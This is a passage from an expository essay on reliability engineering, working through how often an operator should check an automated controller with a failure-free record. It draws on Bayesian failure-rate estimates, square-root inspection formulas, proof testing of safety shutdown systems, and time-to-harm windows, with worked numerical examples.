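| Rate at the upper bound from the rule of three | 1 in 2,200 | 39% |
| Every rate equally likely beforehand (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 in 6,600 | 14% |
| 50% probability of perfection, worst rate otherwise | 1 in 23,600 | 4% |
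| Leaning towards very low rates (a = 0.1, b = 0) | 1 in 66,000 | 1.5% |
| Belief worth one failure in a million hours (a = 1, b = 1,000,000) | 1 in 132,000 | 0.8% |

The estimates from the same six years differ by a factor of sixty, so any checking interval calculated from them is uncertain too. The third row seems the most useful for a controller whose designers can justify the 50%. If they can't, the second row is safer.

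These predictions are strongest for a period no longer than the record, which suggests introducing new systems in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that an airliner may make only about a thousand test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had by then made over 62 million flights. At first, regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failures, they support a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. Confidence in the first passengers' safety still depends on a short record and the assessors' prior.

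### Adding a simple second channel

Sizewell B has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is perfect, and it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Multiplying the two failure probabilities together could understate the chance that both systems fail, because a demand that defeats one may well be difficult for the other too.

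Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a product that is legitimate. They call each system a channel. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and pB the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. If the simple channel is perfect, the plant is safe whatever the complex one does. If it is imperfect, they assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex one does. So

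probability that both fail on a demand ≤ pA × pB

The two probabilities can be multiplied because the simple channel is either perfect or imperfect as a whole, and this does not vary from one demand to the next. A difficult demand makes the complex channel more likely to fail, but it does not affect whether the simple channel is perfect. With pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the chance that both channels fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

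In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and one mistake, such as misunderstanding what the plant needs to be safe, could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability for this, which they suggest setting at 1 in 100,000, bringing the total to about 2 in 100,000. Making the simple channel a hundred times more trustworthy would only lower the total to about 1 in 100,000, because a shared mistake would still be possible.

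The calculation changes if the second channel is a monitor, which cannot do the main system's work but can raise an alarm. The main system now runs continuously, so the result is a rate per hour:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × PB

Here F is the main system's failure rate, PB is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and M is the rate of failures from anything the two share. If the operator's controller fails once in six years and an automatic monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the second term is one undetected failure in 600 years. But if both read the same temperature sensor, which drifts once in 50 years, M is twelve times that rate. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm had this weakness.

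A monitor can also raise false alarms, which may be dangerous in themselves. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor rejected a correct roll-rate reading as implausible. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main instruments for a while. It did what its designers specified, so even a monitor that implemented the specification perfectly would have done the same.

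Suppressing false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer was monitoring the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

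This formula does not apply to the operator's own checks. She may misread a thermometer or arrive too late, so she cannot be called a possibly perfect monitor.

### What weakens a clean record

Every calculation above assumes that future operating conditions will resemble past ones. If the controller has never had to cope with a heatwave at full production, its six years without failure are little evidence of how it would perform in one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) define perfect software as software that will never fail in a specific operating environment, so even a claim of perfection needs a new argument when the environment changes.

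Some of the evidence from a failure-free record may carry over when operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a worked example of a self-driving car that moves to somewhat easier conditions, where adverse scenarios occur 9% of the time instead of 14%. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, the assessor's confidence is 0.844 if the car has no earlier record. It rises to about 0.899 if the car also has 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions. More evidence from the old conditions would add little.

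Updating the software raises a similar problem. If the manufacturer replaced the controller's program six months ago, the new version has only about 4,400 failure-free hours, so by the rule of three, it could still fail as often as every two months. Ignoring the earlier years would be excessive if the change was small, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They cited evidence that, in some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

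Records can also count errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied this problem in software that decides whether a self-driving car needs to intervene. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

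Hidden failures also limit the record, because the t in these formulas runs only to the last check that could have revealed a failure. If the operator last compared the thermometers at six in the morning, then at noon her clean record still ends at six, even if she has read the controller's own display since. The problem is worse for equipment that stands idle, such as the bypass she would open by hand in an emergency. It may have caused no trouble for six years because nobody has touched it. If the staff have instead tested it once a year and it has opened every time, the record is six successes, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 8 chance that it will stick next time.

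Checking more often adds little evidence that a system has been free of failures. If a fault would persist until someone repaired it, one sound comparison today shows that the controller has not developed that fault in the past six years. The 52,000 hourly comparisons add little more, except about faults that come and go. They were mainly useful because they gave someone a chance to discover a failure within an hour.

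## The cheapest checking interval when the failure rate can be estimated

Checking every hour is worth the expense only if each hour of delay in discovering a failure costs a lot. An observer who can estimate that hourly loss, the cost of a check and the failure rate can calculate the cheapest interval between checks.

### The square-root formula

Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan published the standard model in 1963. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, call it the most famous of its kind and list its assumptions. A system starts work at time zero and fails at an unknown time, and only a check can reveal the failure. Each check costs c, takes no time, never misses a failure and does not harm the system. From the failure until the next check, the loss grows by d per hour. The system has no retirement date, so checks continue until one finds the failure.

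The model allows any pattern of lifetimes, but it is simplest when the failure rate λ is constant and small. An observer who checks every T hours spends c/T per hour on checks. A failure is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours and costs dT/2. Failures occur λ times per hour on average, which gives

cost per hour = c/T + λdT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and raises the second. The slope of the total is −c/T² + λd/2, which is zero when

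T = √(2c / (λd))

At this interval the two terms are equal, so the observer loses as much to undetected failures as he or she spends on checks. This gives Moray's terms a measurable meaning. An observer who spends far more on checks than late detection costs is sceptical, and one whose losses from late detection far exceed the spending on checks is complacent. (A textbook chapter with the same title, *Inspection Policies*, points out that shopkeepers can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock, with c as the cost of placing an order and d as the cost of storing goods.)

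Suppose a check costs $50 and an undetected failure costs $10,000 per hour. If the system fails once in 10,000 hours on average, 2c is 100 and λd is 1, so the cheapest interval is 10 hours. Checks and late detection then cost $5 per hour each. If the system fails once in a million hours, the interval is 100 hours and each cost falls to 50 cents per hour. If λ is zero, the interval is infinite, and the observer should never check.

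Making the system a hundred times more reliable therefore cuts the best checking rate to a tenth, whereas a rate proportional to the failure rate would fall to a hundredth. The best rate falls less because failures run longer when checks are rarer, so each remaining check prevents a larger loss.

The average delay of T/2 is an approximation. The exact condition, in *Inspection Policies*, is

e^(λT) − (1 + λT) = λc/d

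In the first example, the exact answer is about six seconds less than 10 hours.

### How much a wrong estimate costs

Using an interval k times the cheapest one multiplies the minimum cost by (k + 1/k)/2, so checking twice or half as often as the cheapest schedule adds only 25%. Since λ is under a square root, an estimate of the failure rate that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two.

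This tolerance helps the plant operator, whose estimates of the failure rate differ by a factor of sixty. If a drift spoils $2,000 of product per hour and her two minutes are worth $5, the formula gives these results.

| Assumption about the failure rate | Cheapest interval | Yearly cost at that interval | Yearly cost of checking once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from the rule of three | 9 hours | $9,400 | $13,800 |
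| Every rate equally likely beforehand | 16 hours | $5,400 | $5,800 |
| 50% probability of perfection, worst rate otherwise | 31 hours | $2,900 | $2,900 |
| Leaning towards very low rates | 51 hours | $1,700 | $2,200 |
| Belief worth one failure in a million hours | 73 hours | $1,200 | $2,000 |

The cheapest interval varies by a factor of eight across these assumptions. Under any of them, checking once a day costs at most about 70% more than the best schedule, while her current hourly checks cost about $44,000 a year. A daily check is therefore a sound choice for drift, even though she hardly knows the failure rate. It would be nearly useless against a jammed valve, where the loss is fixed and she has only forty minutes to prevent it.

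### Putting a failure-free record into the formula

An observer who thought every failure rate equally likely beforehand would estimate λ as 1/t after t failure-free hours. Substituting this into the formula gives

T = √(2ct / d)

The cheapest interval grows with the square root of the number of failure-free hours. With the $50 check and the $10,000 loss, it is 10 hours after 10,000 failure-free hours and 100 hours after a million. The checking rate falls as the record grows but never reaches zero. Over a record of t hours, the observer makes √(2dt/c) checks in total, which comes to 2,000 in the first 10,000 hours and another 18,000 in the next 990,000.

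This square-root rule comes from the 1963 model, with an estimate in place of a known failure rate. It assumes a constant failure rate, unchanging operating conditions, a loss that grows steadily with delay, and harmless checks that never miss a failure. *Optimal Scheduling of Replacement and Inspection* also covers the case in which engineers know the general pattern of failures but not the rate.

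The rule also depends on the estimate 1/t. A cautious observer could use the upper bound of 3/t instead and check 1.7 times as often. If 1/t turned out to be right, checking this often would add only 15% to the cost.

Believing that the system might be perfect has a much larger effect. If an observer initially thinks the system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once every 10,000 hours on average, the cheapest interval after 50,000 failure-free hours is 122 hours, compared with 22 under the square-root rule. After 100,000 hours, it is about two months, compared with 32 hours. The result is this extreme because the observer ruled out failure rates such as one in a million hours from the start, and few observers could justify doing that.

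Real equipment has a retirement date, and checking should stop shortly before it. The conclusion that checking should never stop applies only to a system that runs indefinitely, as the model assumes. Once the time left is less than about 1.4 times the calculated interval, even a single check halfway through that time would cost more than it saves. With a failure rate of one in a million hours and the same costs as before, checks stop being worthwhile about six days before the equipment is scrapped.

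### Sheridan's supervisor

In the 1963 model, a check reveals only whether the system has failed. A human supervisor often learns more, such as how far and in which direction a temperature has drifted, and can adjust the controls. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gave a procedure for choosing how long such a supervisor should wait between samples. He assumed that the supervisor resets the controls after each sample, using the best information available.

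His method, Bayesian preposterior analysis, values information before anyone has it. The supervisor considers each reading that the next sample might give, how likely it is, and how much the best response to it would be worth. Averaging that worth over the possible readings, weighted by their likelihood, gives the expected payoff from sampling. The value of the sample is this payoff minus the expected payoff of the best setting chosen without sampling. A sample is worth taking if its value exceeds its cost.

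The plant operator can apply the same reasoning to a single check. Suppose she last checked the controller 24 hours ago and, if she doesn't check now, can't check again for eight hours. With a failure rate of 1 in 52,600 per hour, the chance that it has already started to drift is about 1 in 2,200. If it has, checking now would save eight hours of spoiled product, or $16,000. The check is therefore worth about $7.30 and costs $5, so she should make it. If she had last checked only eight hours ago, the check would be worth about $2.40 and she should skip it. If she couldn't act on a drift until the next shift arrived, the check would be worth nothing, however long ago she last checked.

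This approach can also lead to a square-root formula for the checking interval. Suppose a temperature wanders at random, so that the expected squared error of the last reading grows in proportion to its age, and the loss is proportional to that squared error. The average loss then grows with T/2, as it does for undetected failures. But if the temperature tends to return to normal, an old reading eventually becomes worthless and the loss per hour stops growing. In that case, if samples are expensive enough, the supervisor should leave the controls at their average setting and take no readings.

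*Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) compared people's sampling with the optimal strategy. Participants had to predict a randomly varying signal, and their score depended on a penalty for sampling and the squared error of their predictions. They were consistently reluctant to choose a long interval, even when it was optimal. In Moray's terms, they were sceptical. However, their signal was always changing, so every sample gave them new information, which is not true of checks on a controller that has never failed.

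### Systems that age

Mechanical parts wear out, so their failure rate rises and the checks should come closer together. Barlow and his colleagues gave a procedure for finding the best schedule. The observer first sets a trial time for the first check, at which the expected loss from an undetected failure equals the cost of one check. Each later check then follows from the two before it:

next interval = (F(now) − F(last check)) / f(now) − c/d

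Here F is the probability that the system has failed by a given age, and f is the rate at which that probability is rising. The first check was too late if the intervals start to grow, and too early if an interval comes out negative. In either case, the observer adjusts the time of the first check and recalculates the intervals.

*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a shortcut for frequent checks, which treats them as a continuous flow whose rate can vary. The best rate at age t is

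checks per hour = √(dλ(t) / (2c))

This shortcut is the square-root formula with the failure rate at that age in place of a constant rate. *Inspection Policies* compares it with the exact schedule for a part whose failure rate rises in proportion to its age. The part lasts about 440 hours on average, and one check costs as much as ten hours of undetected failure. In the exact schedule, the first check comes at 206 hours and the second 102 hours later, and the interval shrinks to 47 hours by the fourteenth check. The shortcut gives a first check at 178 hours and later intervals of 105 and 50 hours.

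Such differences hardly matter. For another ageing pattern, Kaio and Osaki found that the shortcut cost less than 0.5% more than the exact schedule, and they recommended using whichever method is most convenient. Unlike Barlow's procedure, the shortcut also works when the failure rate falls with age. It is therefore useful for a failure-free record, where the observer's falling estimate of the failure rate can replace λ(t).

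### Checks that miss failures

An operator may misread a thermometer, or a test may not exercise the part that has failed. If each check has a separate probability b of missing an existing failure, the average delay rises from T/2 to T/2 + bT/(1 − b), and the cheapest interval becomes

T = √(2c(1 − b) / (λd(1 + b)))

Moderately unreliable checks should be done more often. In the example with a 10-hour interval, checks that miss one failure in ten should come every 9 hours, and checks that miss half should come every 5.8 hours.

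The extra checking is not always worth its cost. If the checks miss 99% of failures, the formula gives an interval of 43 minutes, at a cost of $70 per hour. But if a failure would become obvious within a day without checks, not checking would cost at most $24 per hour. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* develops a rule for deciding whether imperfect checks are worth making, based on the costs and the likelihood of detecting a failure.

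Kaio and Osaki found that when checks can miss failures, the first interval should be longer than the rest, even if the failure rate is constant. This is because a new system is certainly working, while one that has just passed a check may already have failed undetected. With a failure rate of one in 50 hours and checks that miss one failure in ten, their best schedule has the first check after 15.1 hours and later checks every 13.4 hours. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for any pattern of lifetimes and allows for checks that take time.

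All this assumes that a later check might catch a failure that an earlier one missed. Checking more often doesn't help if the check can never reveal the fault. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have copied the GPS position onto their chart every minute without discovering that the antenna had come loose.

### Checks that interrupt or damage the system

Some checks put the system out of action while they last. If each one takes s hours, the system is unavailable for a fraction s/T of the time because of checks and λT/2 because of undetected failures. These terms have the same form as the cost formula, so the interval that keeps the system available for the most time is

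T = √(2s / λ)

For a two-hour test and a failure rate of 4.1 in a million hours, the best checking interval is 988 hours, or about six weeks. Even then, the system is unavailable 0.4% of the time, and testing it more often would increase that percentage.

Checks can also cause failures. *An optimal choice problem for a set of checking procedures* (1992) describes each possible check by its chances of passing a working item, overlooking a failure and causing a new one. Kaio and Osaki mention a model by Wattanapanom and Shaw in which every inspection wears the system down a little.

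If a check can cause damage, the effect on the cheapest interval depends on when the damage shows. Suppose one check in 1,000 accidentally shuts down the plant, at a cost of $200,000. This raises the expected cost of each check from $50 to $250, and the cheapest interval from 10 hours to 22.

Suppose that after one check in 10,000 a technician leaves a wire disconnected, which disables the system until the next check. Checking half as often would halve the number of these mistakes but make each last twice as long, so the system spends one ten-thousandth of its time disabled in this way whatever the interval. This costs an average of $1 per hour, and only a better checking procedure would reduce it. For a system that fails once in a million hours, checks and late detection together also cost $1 per hour on the cheapest schedule.

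### Proof tests of safety shutdown systems

Oil, gas and chemical plants have separate safety systems that shut valves or release pressure in an emergency. These systems may stand idle for months, and a fault can stay hidden until an emergency. Engineers look for these faults with proof tests, such as simulating a high pressure reading and checking whether the valve moves. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator (HSE), explains that the probability of the system not working keeps rising until someone finds the fault and repairs it.

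In this calculation, λ is the rate of dangerous failures that the system's own diagnostics do not detect. The probability that the system has failed is close to zero just after a test and about λT just before the next. On average, then,

average unavailability = λT / 2

*Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) applies this to a system with 1.6 such failures per million hours. The system would fail to respond to 0.7% of emergencies if tested every year, 1.4% if tested every two years, and 7% if tested every ten years. IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industry, grades safety systems by the percentage of emergencies they would miss, and one boundary between grades is at 1%. Switching from yearly to two-yearly tests therefore lowers this system's grade, even if the equipment stays the same.

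Engineers usually start from a target for unavailability and work back to the interval. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, give the example of a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a valve that together release gas from a drum to a flare. Their failure rates add up to 4.1 per million hours, and the target is an unavailability of 0.005. Setting λT/2 equal to 0.005 gives

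T = 2 × 0.005 / 0.0000041 = 2,439 hours

This means between three and four tests a year. If each test disabled the system for two hours while the plant kept running, the interval would have to be shorter, at most about 1,900 hours, because the downtime during tests would also count against the target.

If engineers choose the interval to meet a target unavailability instead of to minimise cost, it is inversely proportional to λ, so a system a hundred times more reliable needs a hundredth of the tests instead of a tenth. They accept the same unavailability even if they could reduce it cheaply. One reason to prefer targets, given in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* (Vatn, 2024), is that a cost calculation requires an explicit price for safety, which is controversial.

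A target still implies a dollar cost for an accident, even if nobody states it. In the flare example, the system has to respond to high pressure twice a year, and the figures imply that a mechanical back-up fails one time in 100. Each hour of undetected failure therefore carries about a 2.3 in a million chance of an accident. If a test costs $2,000, the target's interval of 2,439 hours is the cheapest only if an accident costs about $72 million. If an accident costs more, the plant should test more often than the target requires.

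A strict target can require an impractical amount of testing. With 20 emergencies a year and a tolerable accident rate ten times lower, the same formula gives a test every 24 hours. Lundteigen and colleagues consider this unrealistic and expect that testing so often would wear out the equipment. They suggest counting real emergencies in which the system worked as tests.

Proof tests also miss some faults. Green and Bell mention blocked pipes to the sensors and valves that move but do not close fully. HSE gives the example of canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which nobody can test without destroying them. Faults that the tests cannot reveal accumulate until someone overhauls or replaces the component. Green and Bell calculate that if yearly tests reveal 90% of a component's dangerous faults, its average unavailability over ten years is nearly twice what it would be with perfect tests.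 If the tests reveal only half of the faults, it is more than five times what it would be with perfect tests.

### Lengthening the interval after a good record

*Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008), written for the Norwegian oil and gas industry, describes how much less often owners may test safety systems that have a good record. It relies on evidence from many similar devices, which the plant operator with her single controller does not have. In one example, 35 valves have run for three years, or about 920,000 valve-hours, without a dangerous failure. The designers had assumed 2.9 failures per million hours and yearly tests.

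When a record contains no failures, the guidelines require the engineer to combine it with the designers' figure, which here gives about 0.8 failures per million hours. Lengthening the interval in proportion would allow a test every 43 months, but the guidelines allow at most a doubling of the original interval. Doubling also requires the upper end of the range of plausible failure rates to be below the designers' figure. Here the upper end is 2.5 per million hours, which is low enough, so the new interval is 24 months. The square-root formula gives almost the same interval, about 23 months, but the match is a coincidence. Hauge and Lundteigen describe their simpler rule of halving or doubling the interval as probably not cost-optimal.

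Vatn's procedure repeats the calculation at regular intervals, such as every three years, and deliberately uses a failure rate somewhat above the best estimate. It also gives older data less weight, because a component's early years may be a poor guide to its condition once it starts to deteriorate. But when there are no failures, this weighting also shrinks the designers' original allowance for failures, so the estimated rate falls faster than it would if old data kept their full weight.

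Hauge and Lundteigen say that, besides considering the statistics, engineers should ask three questions before lengthening an interval: whether staff recorded and classified every failure correctly, whether the tests reveal all the dangerous faults, and whether the equipment might start to wear out before the next test. Their 2008 guideline also limits the interval to 36 months, however good the record. This was the longest time between planned shutdowns on Norwegian installations, and they thought safety-critical equipment should not go untested for longer. A later edition from the same Norwegian research institute, SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), still includes methods for updating failure rates and test intervals.

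## Setting the rate by how fast a fault becomes dangerous

The Norwegian limit of 36 months comes from the timetable of plant shutdowns, but a limit can also come from how quickly a fault becomes dangerous. If a jammed valve bursts a vessel within an hour, a test every six weeks will almost never catch the jam in time, whether such valves jam once a year or once in a thousand years.

### The time-to-harm rule

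One way to set the rate is to ignore how often faults occur and consider only how fast they develop. The observer picks the fastest credible fault, meaning the one that would do harm soonest among those worth guarding against, and checks often enough to catch it. Let H be the time from the first visible sign of this fault to the harm, and R the time needed to correct it, counted from the start of the check that reveals it. The worst time for a fault to appear is just after a check, because it then goes unseen until the next one. That next check has to come with at least R to spare, so the longest safe interval equals the detection window:

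w = H − R

If a fault causes harm 60 seconds after its first sign and the response takes 15 seconds, the checks can be up to 45 seconds apart. If they were 50 seconds apart, a fault that appeared just after a check would leave only 10 seconds for the 15-second response.

For the plant operator, H is the 40 minutes between the valve jamming and the vessel bursting. Comparing the thermometers takes her two minutes. If reaching and opening the bypass takes another eight, her window is 30 minutes. The 40-minute window assumed so far allowed no time for the response.

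A faster response widens the window as much as a slower fault does. If she could open the bypass from the control room in one minute, R would fall to three minutes and w would rise to 37. When R is close to H, even a small delay takes up a large share of the window. In the 60-second example, a response of 30 seconds instead of 15 shortens the interval from 45 seconds to 30, and a response of 55 seconds shortens it to five. Bainbridge warns that manual skills decay without use, so a response time that engineers measured when the plant was new may be too short after six years in which nobody has needed to respond.

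The rule is attractive because it doesn't require a failure rate. The operator's estimates of that rate differ by a factor of sixty, whereas H and R don't depend on the six years without a failure. The rule also turns a vague worry about severity into a definite number, but that number depends on how fast the harm arrives, not on how bad it is. If two faults develop equally fast, the rule gives them the same checking rate, even if one would spoil a batch of product and the other would kill a hundred people.

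### The chance of catching a fault in time

An observer who cannot keep to the interval w will still catch some faults. If the checks come regularly and a fault is equally likely to appear at any moment, then

chance of catching it = min(1, w/T)

With a window of 45 seconds, a check every 90 seconds catches half the faults. A check every 45 seconds catches all of them, and more frequent checks add nothing.

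People with other work to do rarely check at regular intervals. Suppose instead that a check is equally likely at any moment, regardless of when the last one took place, and that T is the average time between checks. The chance that no check falls within the window is e^(−w/T), by the same reasoning that gives the chance of a failure-free record, so

chance of catching it = 1 − e^(−w/T)

| Average time between checks | Faults caught by regular checks | Faults caught by checks at random moments |
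|---|---|---|
| 4w | 25% | 22% |
| 2w | 50% | 39% |
| w | 100% | 63% |
| w/2 | 100% | 86% |
| w/3 | 100% | 95% |
| w/5 | 100% | 99% |

Irregular timing hardly matters when checks are rare, but it matters a lot near the limit. If the operator averages one check every 30 minutes but fits them in whenever she has a spare moment, she will miss more than a third of jams. To catch 99% of them this way, she would have to check every six and a half minutes on average. A timer would be much cheaper. (Random checks are more useful against an inspected party who can choose when to cheat.)

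### A model in which reliability makes no difference

Moray's definitions depend on an optimal rate, and Bagheri and Jamieson calculated one for a common laboratory flight simulation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Participants keep an aircraft on target with a joystick, manage its fuel and watch four engine gauges. Automation corrects most of the gauges' malfunctions. When it doesn't, the participant has ten seconds to notice and correct the malfunction before the gauge resets itself and the computer records a miss.

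Bagheri and Jamieson measured how performance on each task depended on how often people looked at it. They paced the looks with a metronome and fitted a smooth curve to the results for each task. Assuming a person could look once per second, they searched for the division of attention that gave the lowest total penalty. The best strategy was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the joystick task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. These intervals were almost the same whether the automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions or 56.25%.

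The interval for the gauges is less than half of the ten seconds available, partly because participants needed some of that time to respond. In the fitted curve, misses also fall gradually as looks become more frequent, without reaching zero at a definite interval, so extra looks still reduce misses in the model.

Bagheri and Jamieson noticed that someone looking at the gauges every 4.3 seconds would catch almost all of the malfunctions even without the automation. The automation therefore saves the operator some corrections but no monitoring, so it is unclear what it is for.

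But reliability makes so little difference partly because the experiment defined cost by the percentage of automation failures that a participant missed. In a ten-minute block with 16 malfunctions, the more reliable automation left two uncorrected and the less reliable one left seven, but missing both carried the same cost as missing all seven. If each missed failure had carried a fixed cost, monitoring the less reliable automation would have been worth three and a half times as much, and the best division of attention would probably have differed. The experiment is good evidence that the looking rate needed to catch a given percentage of failures doesn't depend on how many there are. But the failure rate still affects whether catching that percentage is worth the effort.

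### Adding the cost of checks

Suppose that each check costs c and each missed fault costs a fixed amount K. If regular checks are at least w apart, a fault escapes with probability 1 − w/T, so

cost per hour = c/T + λK(1 − w/T) = λK + (c − λKw)/T

The interval T appears only in the last term. If λKw is larger than c, that term is negative, and shortening the interval always saves money until T reaches w. Beyond that point, extra checks cost more and catch nothing more. If λKw is smaller than c, lengthening the interval always saves money, and the cheapest policy is never to check. The observer should therefore check every w hours if

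λ > c / (Kw)

and otherwise not at all.

This all-or-nothing result is very different from the square-root formula, under which a check becomes more valuable the longer the observer waits. With a fixed window, a check can only help with faults that appeared within the last w hours. The chance of such a fault is λw, so the check prevents an expected loss of λKw however long ago the previous check was. This means that if one check is worth making, the next one is too.

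When an accident would be a disaster, the threshold can be extremely low. If a check costs $1, an accident costs $1 billion and the window is one hour, then the threshold c/(Kw) is one failure per billion hours. Checking every hour is worthwhile if the system fails, on average, at least once in about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, no single machine could run long enough to rule out a higher failure rate, so experience alone could never justify giving up the checks. That would take another kind of argument, such as a convincing demonstration that the fault is physically impossible.

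The operator's figures are less extreme. If a burst vessel would cost $100 million, her threshold is 5 / (100,000,000 × 0.5), or one jam in 10 million hours. All five estimates of the controller's failure rate, based on its record and various prior beliefs, are above this, the lowest by a factor of almost ten. She should therefore check for jams every half hour, at a cost of about $88,000 a year. That is 48 times as often as the daily check that was enough for drift, even though the controller and its record are the same.

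But those estimates cover every kind of controller failure, and only some failures jam the valve. If one in twenty did, the lowest estimate would fall below the threshold, and by that estimate she should not check for jams at all. The other four would still support a check every half hour. Checking unnecessarily wastes $10 an hour, while not checking costs about $1,900 an hour in expected losses if the controller jams once in 52,600 hours on average.

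When the possible loss is modest, a failure-free record can be enough to justify ending the checks. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimate of λ after t failure-free hours is 1/t, which falls below the threshold once t exceeds Kw/c. For the burst vessel, that takes 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years. If a jam would only ruin $100,000 of equipment, it takes 10,000 hours, so the operator could stop checking for jams after 14 months.

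### Why the jump is less abrupt in practice

The all-or-nothing result assumes a constant failure rate, checks that never miss a fault, and a window of fixed length. Few real systems meet all three conditions.

The failure rate may vary with circumstances. For example, a valve may be more likely to jam just after an overhaul or during a cold start. The observer should then check every w hours while the rate is above the threshold and stop while it is below. The average amount of checking over a year rises gradually as the rate spends more of the year above the threshold.

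Checks may also miss faults. Suppose the operator has a separate 10% chance of misreading the thermometers on each check, and that the controller jams once in 52,600 hours. Complete protection for one window is worth λKw, or about $950. The first check in each window provides 90% of that, worth $855. A second check matters only if the first one missed the jam, so it adds about $86. A third adds $8.60, which is still more than its $5 cost, and a fourth adds 86 cents, which is not. She should therefore check three times in each window, or every ten minutes. In general, if each check misses a fault with probability b, the nth check per window is worth making when

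λKw(1 − b)b^(n−1) > c

The best checking rate now rises in several steps instead of a single jump, and each step requires a failure rate 1/b times as high as the last. Reliability again affects the best interval, but only weakly: across the operator's five estimates, the interval ranges from 10 to 30 minutes.

The length of the window may vary too. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* covers a related problem, in which symptoms appear a random time after a system fails. An inspection is useful only before then, because the symptoms reveal the failure. Losses build up at a constant rate until the failure is detected, and for some patterns of failure an iterative procedure finds the cheapest schedule.

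A random window has a similar effect when the loss is a single accident. Suppose that, once a fault has appeared, the last chance to correct it is equally likely to pass at any moment, and that w is now the average window. Regular checks then catch a fraction (w/T)(1 − e^(−T/w)) of the faults. Minimising the cost gives the condition

(1 + T/w) e^(−T/w) = 1 − c/(λKw)

This has a solution only if λ exceeds c/(Kw), so the threshold for checking at all does not change. But just above the threshold the best interval is very long, and it shortens steadily as the failure rate rises.

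| Failure rate as a multiple of c/(Kw) | Fixed window, perfect checks | Fixed window, checks that miss one fault in ten | Random window averaging w, perfect checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | never | never |
| 1.2 | w | w | 3.2w |
| 2 | w | w | 1.7w |
| 20 | w | w/2 | 0.35w |
| 200 | w | w/3 | 0.10w |

At high failure rates, the last column approaches the square-root formula, with K/w as the loss rate d. This is because, with a random window, each hour that a fault goes unnoticed carries about the same risk of an accident. So the all-or-nothing answer applies when harm follows a fault after a fixed time, and the square-root answer applies when harm may come at any time.

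If the operator's window were random and averaged 30 minutes, she would need to check about every three minutes, because many of the windows would be very short. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for a vessel that heats at a fairly predictable speed. If her window always lasted between 20 and 40 minutes, a check every 20 minutes would catch every jam.

### When there are more systems than time

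Checking every three minutes would also take up two-thirds of her shift. Each check would then cost far more than $5, because the less spare time she has, the more valuable the work she must give up. Even with one two-minute check every half hour, fifteen systems like the controller would take up her whole shift.

If she is responsible for more than fifteen, she cannot follow the time-to-harm rule for all of them. The cost formula suggests checking some at the full rate and the others not at all, rather than checking them all less often. Each check prevents an expected loss of λKw, so she should rank the systems by λKw per minute of checking time and work down the list until her shift is full. If two systems have the same accident cost, window length and checking time, she should drop the more reliable one.

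The failure rate therefore matters most to an observer who is short of time. There is also a case for giving her fewer systems, because even those at the bottom of the list may each be well worth checking every half hour. Hiring a second operator would be cheaper than leaving one of them unchecked if the expected loss from doing so exceeded the second operator's wages.

### Which faults count as credible

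The time-to-harm rule depends heavily on the choice of the fastest credible fault. Suppose an engineer says that a blocked cooling pipe, which the plant has never had, would leave a window of only five minutes. If the operator accepts this as credible, she has to check six times as often as she would for a jammed valve. Someone else may then think of a fault with a one-minute window, and the rule gives no reason to stop looking for faster ones.

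The cost formula gives a reason. The threshold failure rate, c/(Kw), is about one in 1.7 million hours for the blocked pipe, six times the threshold for a jam. A faster fault has to be more probable to justify checking for it, because each check covers a shorter period. For this purpose, a fault could reasonably be called credible if its failure rate is above the threshold for its own window. (If several fast faults are possible, the sum of each one's rate times its window should be compared with c/K.) But this definition requires an estimate of how often an unseen fault occurs, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Anyone who leaves a fault off the list because it is "not credible" has made such an estimate, usually without writing it down.

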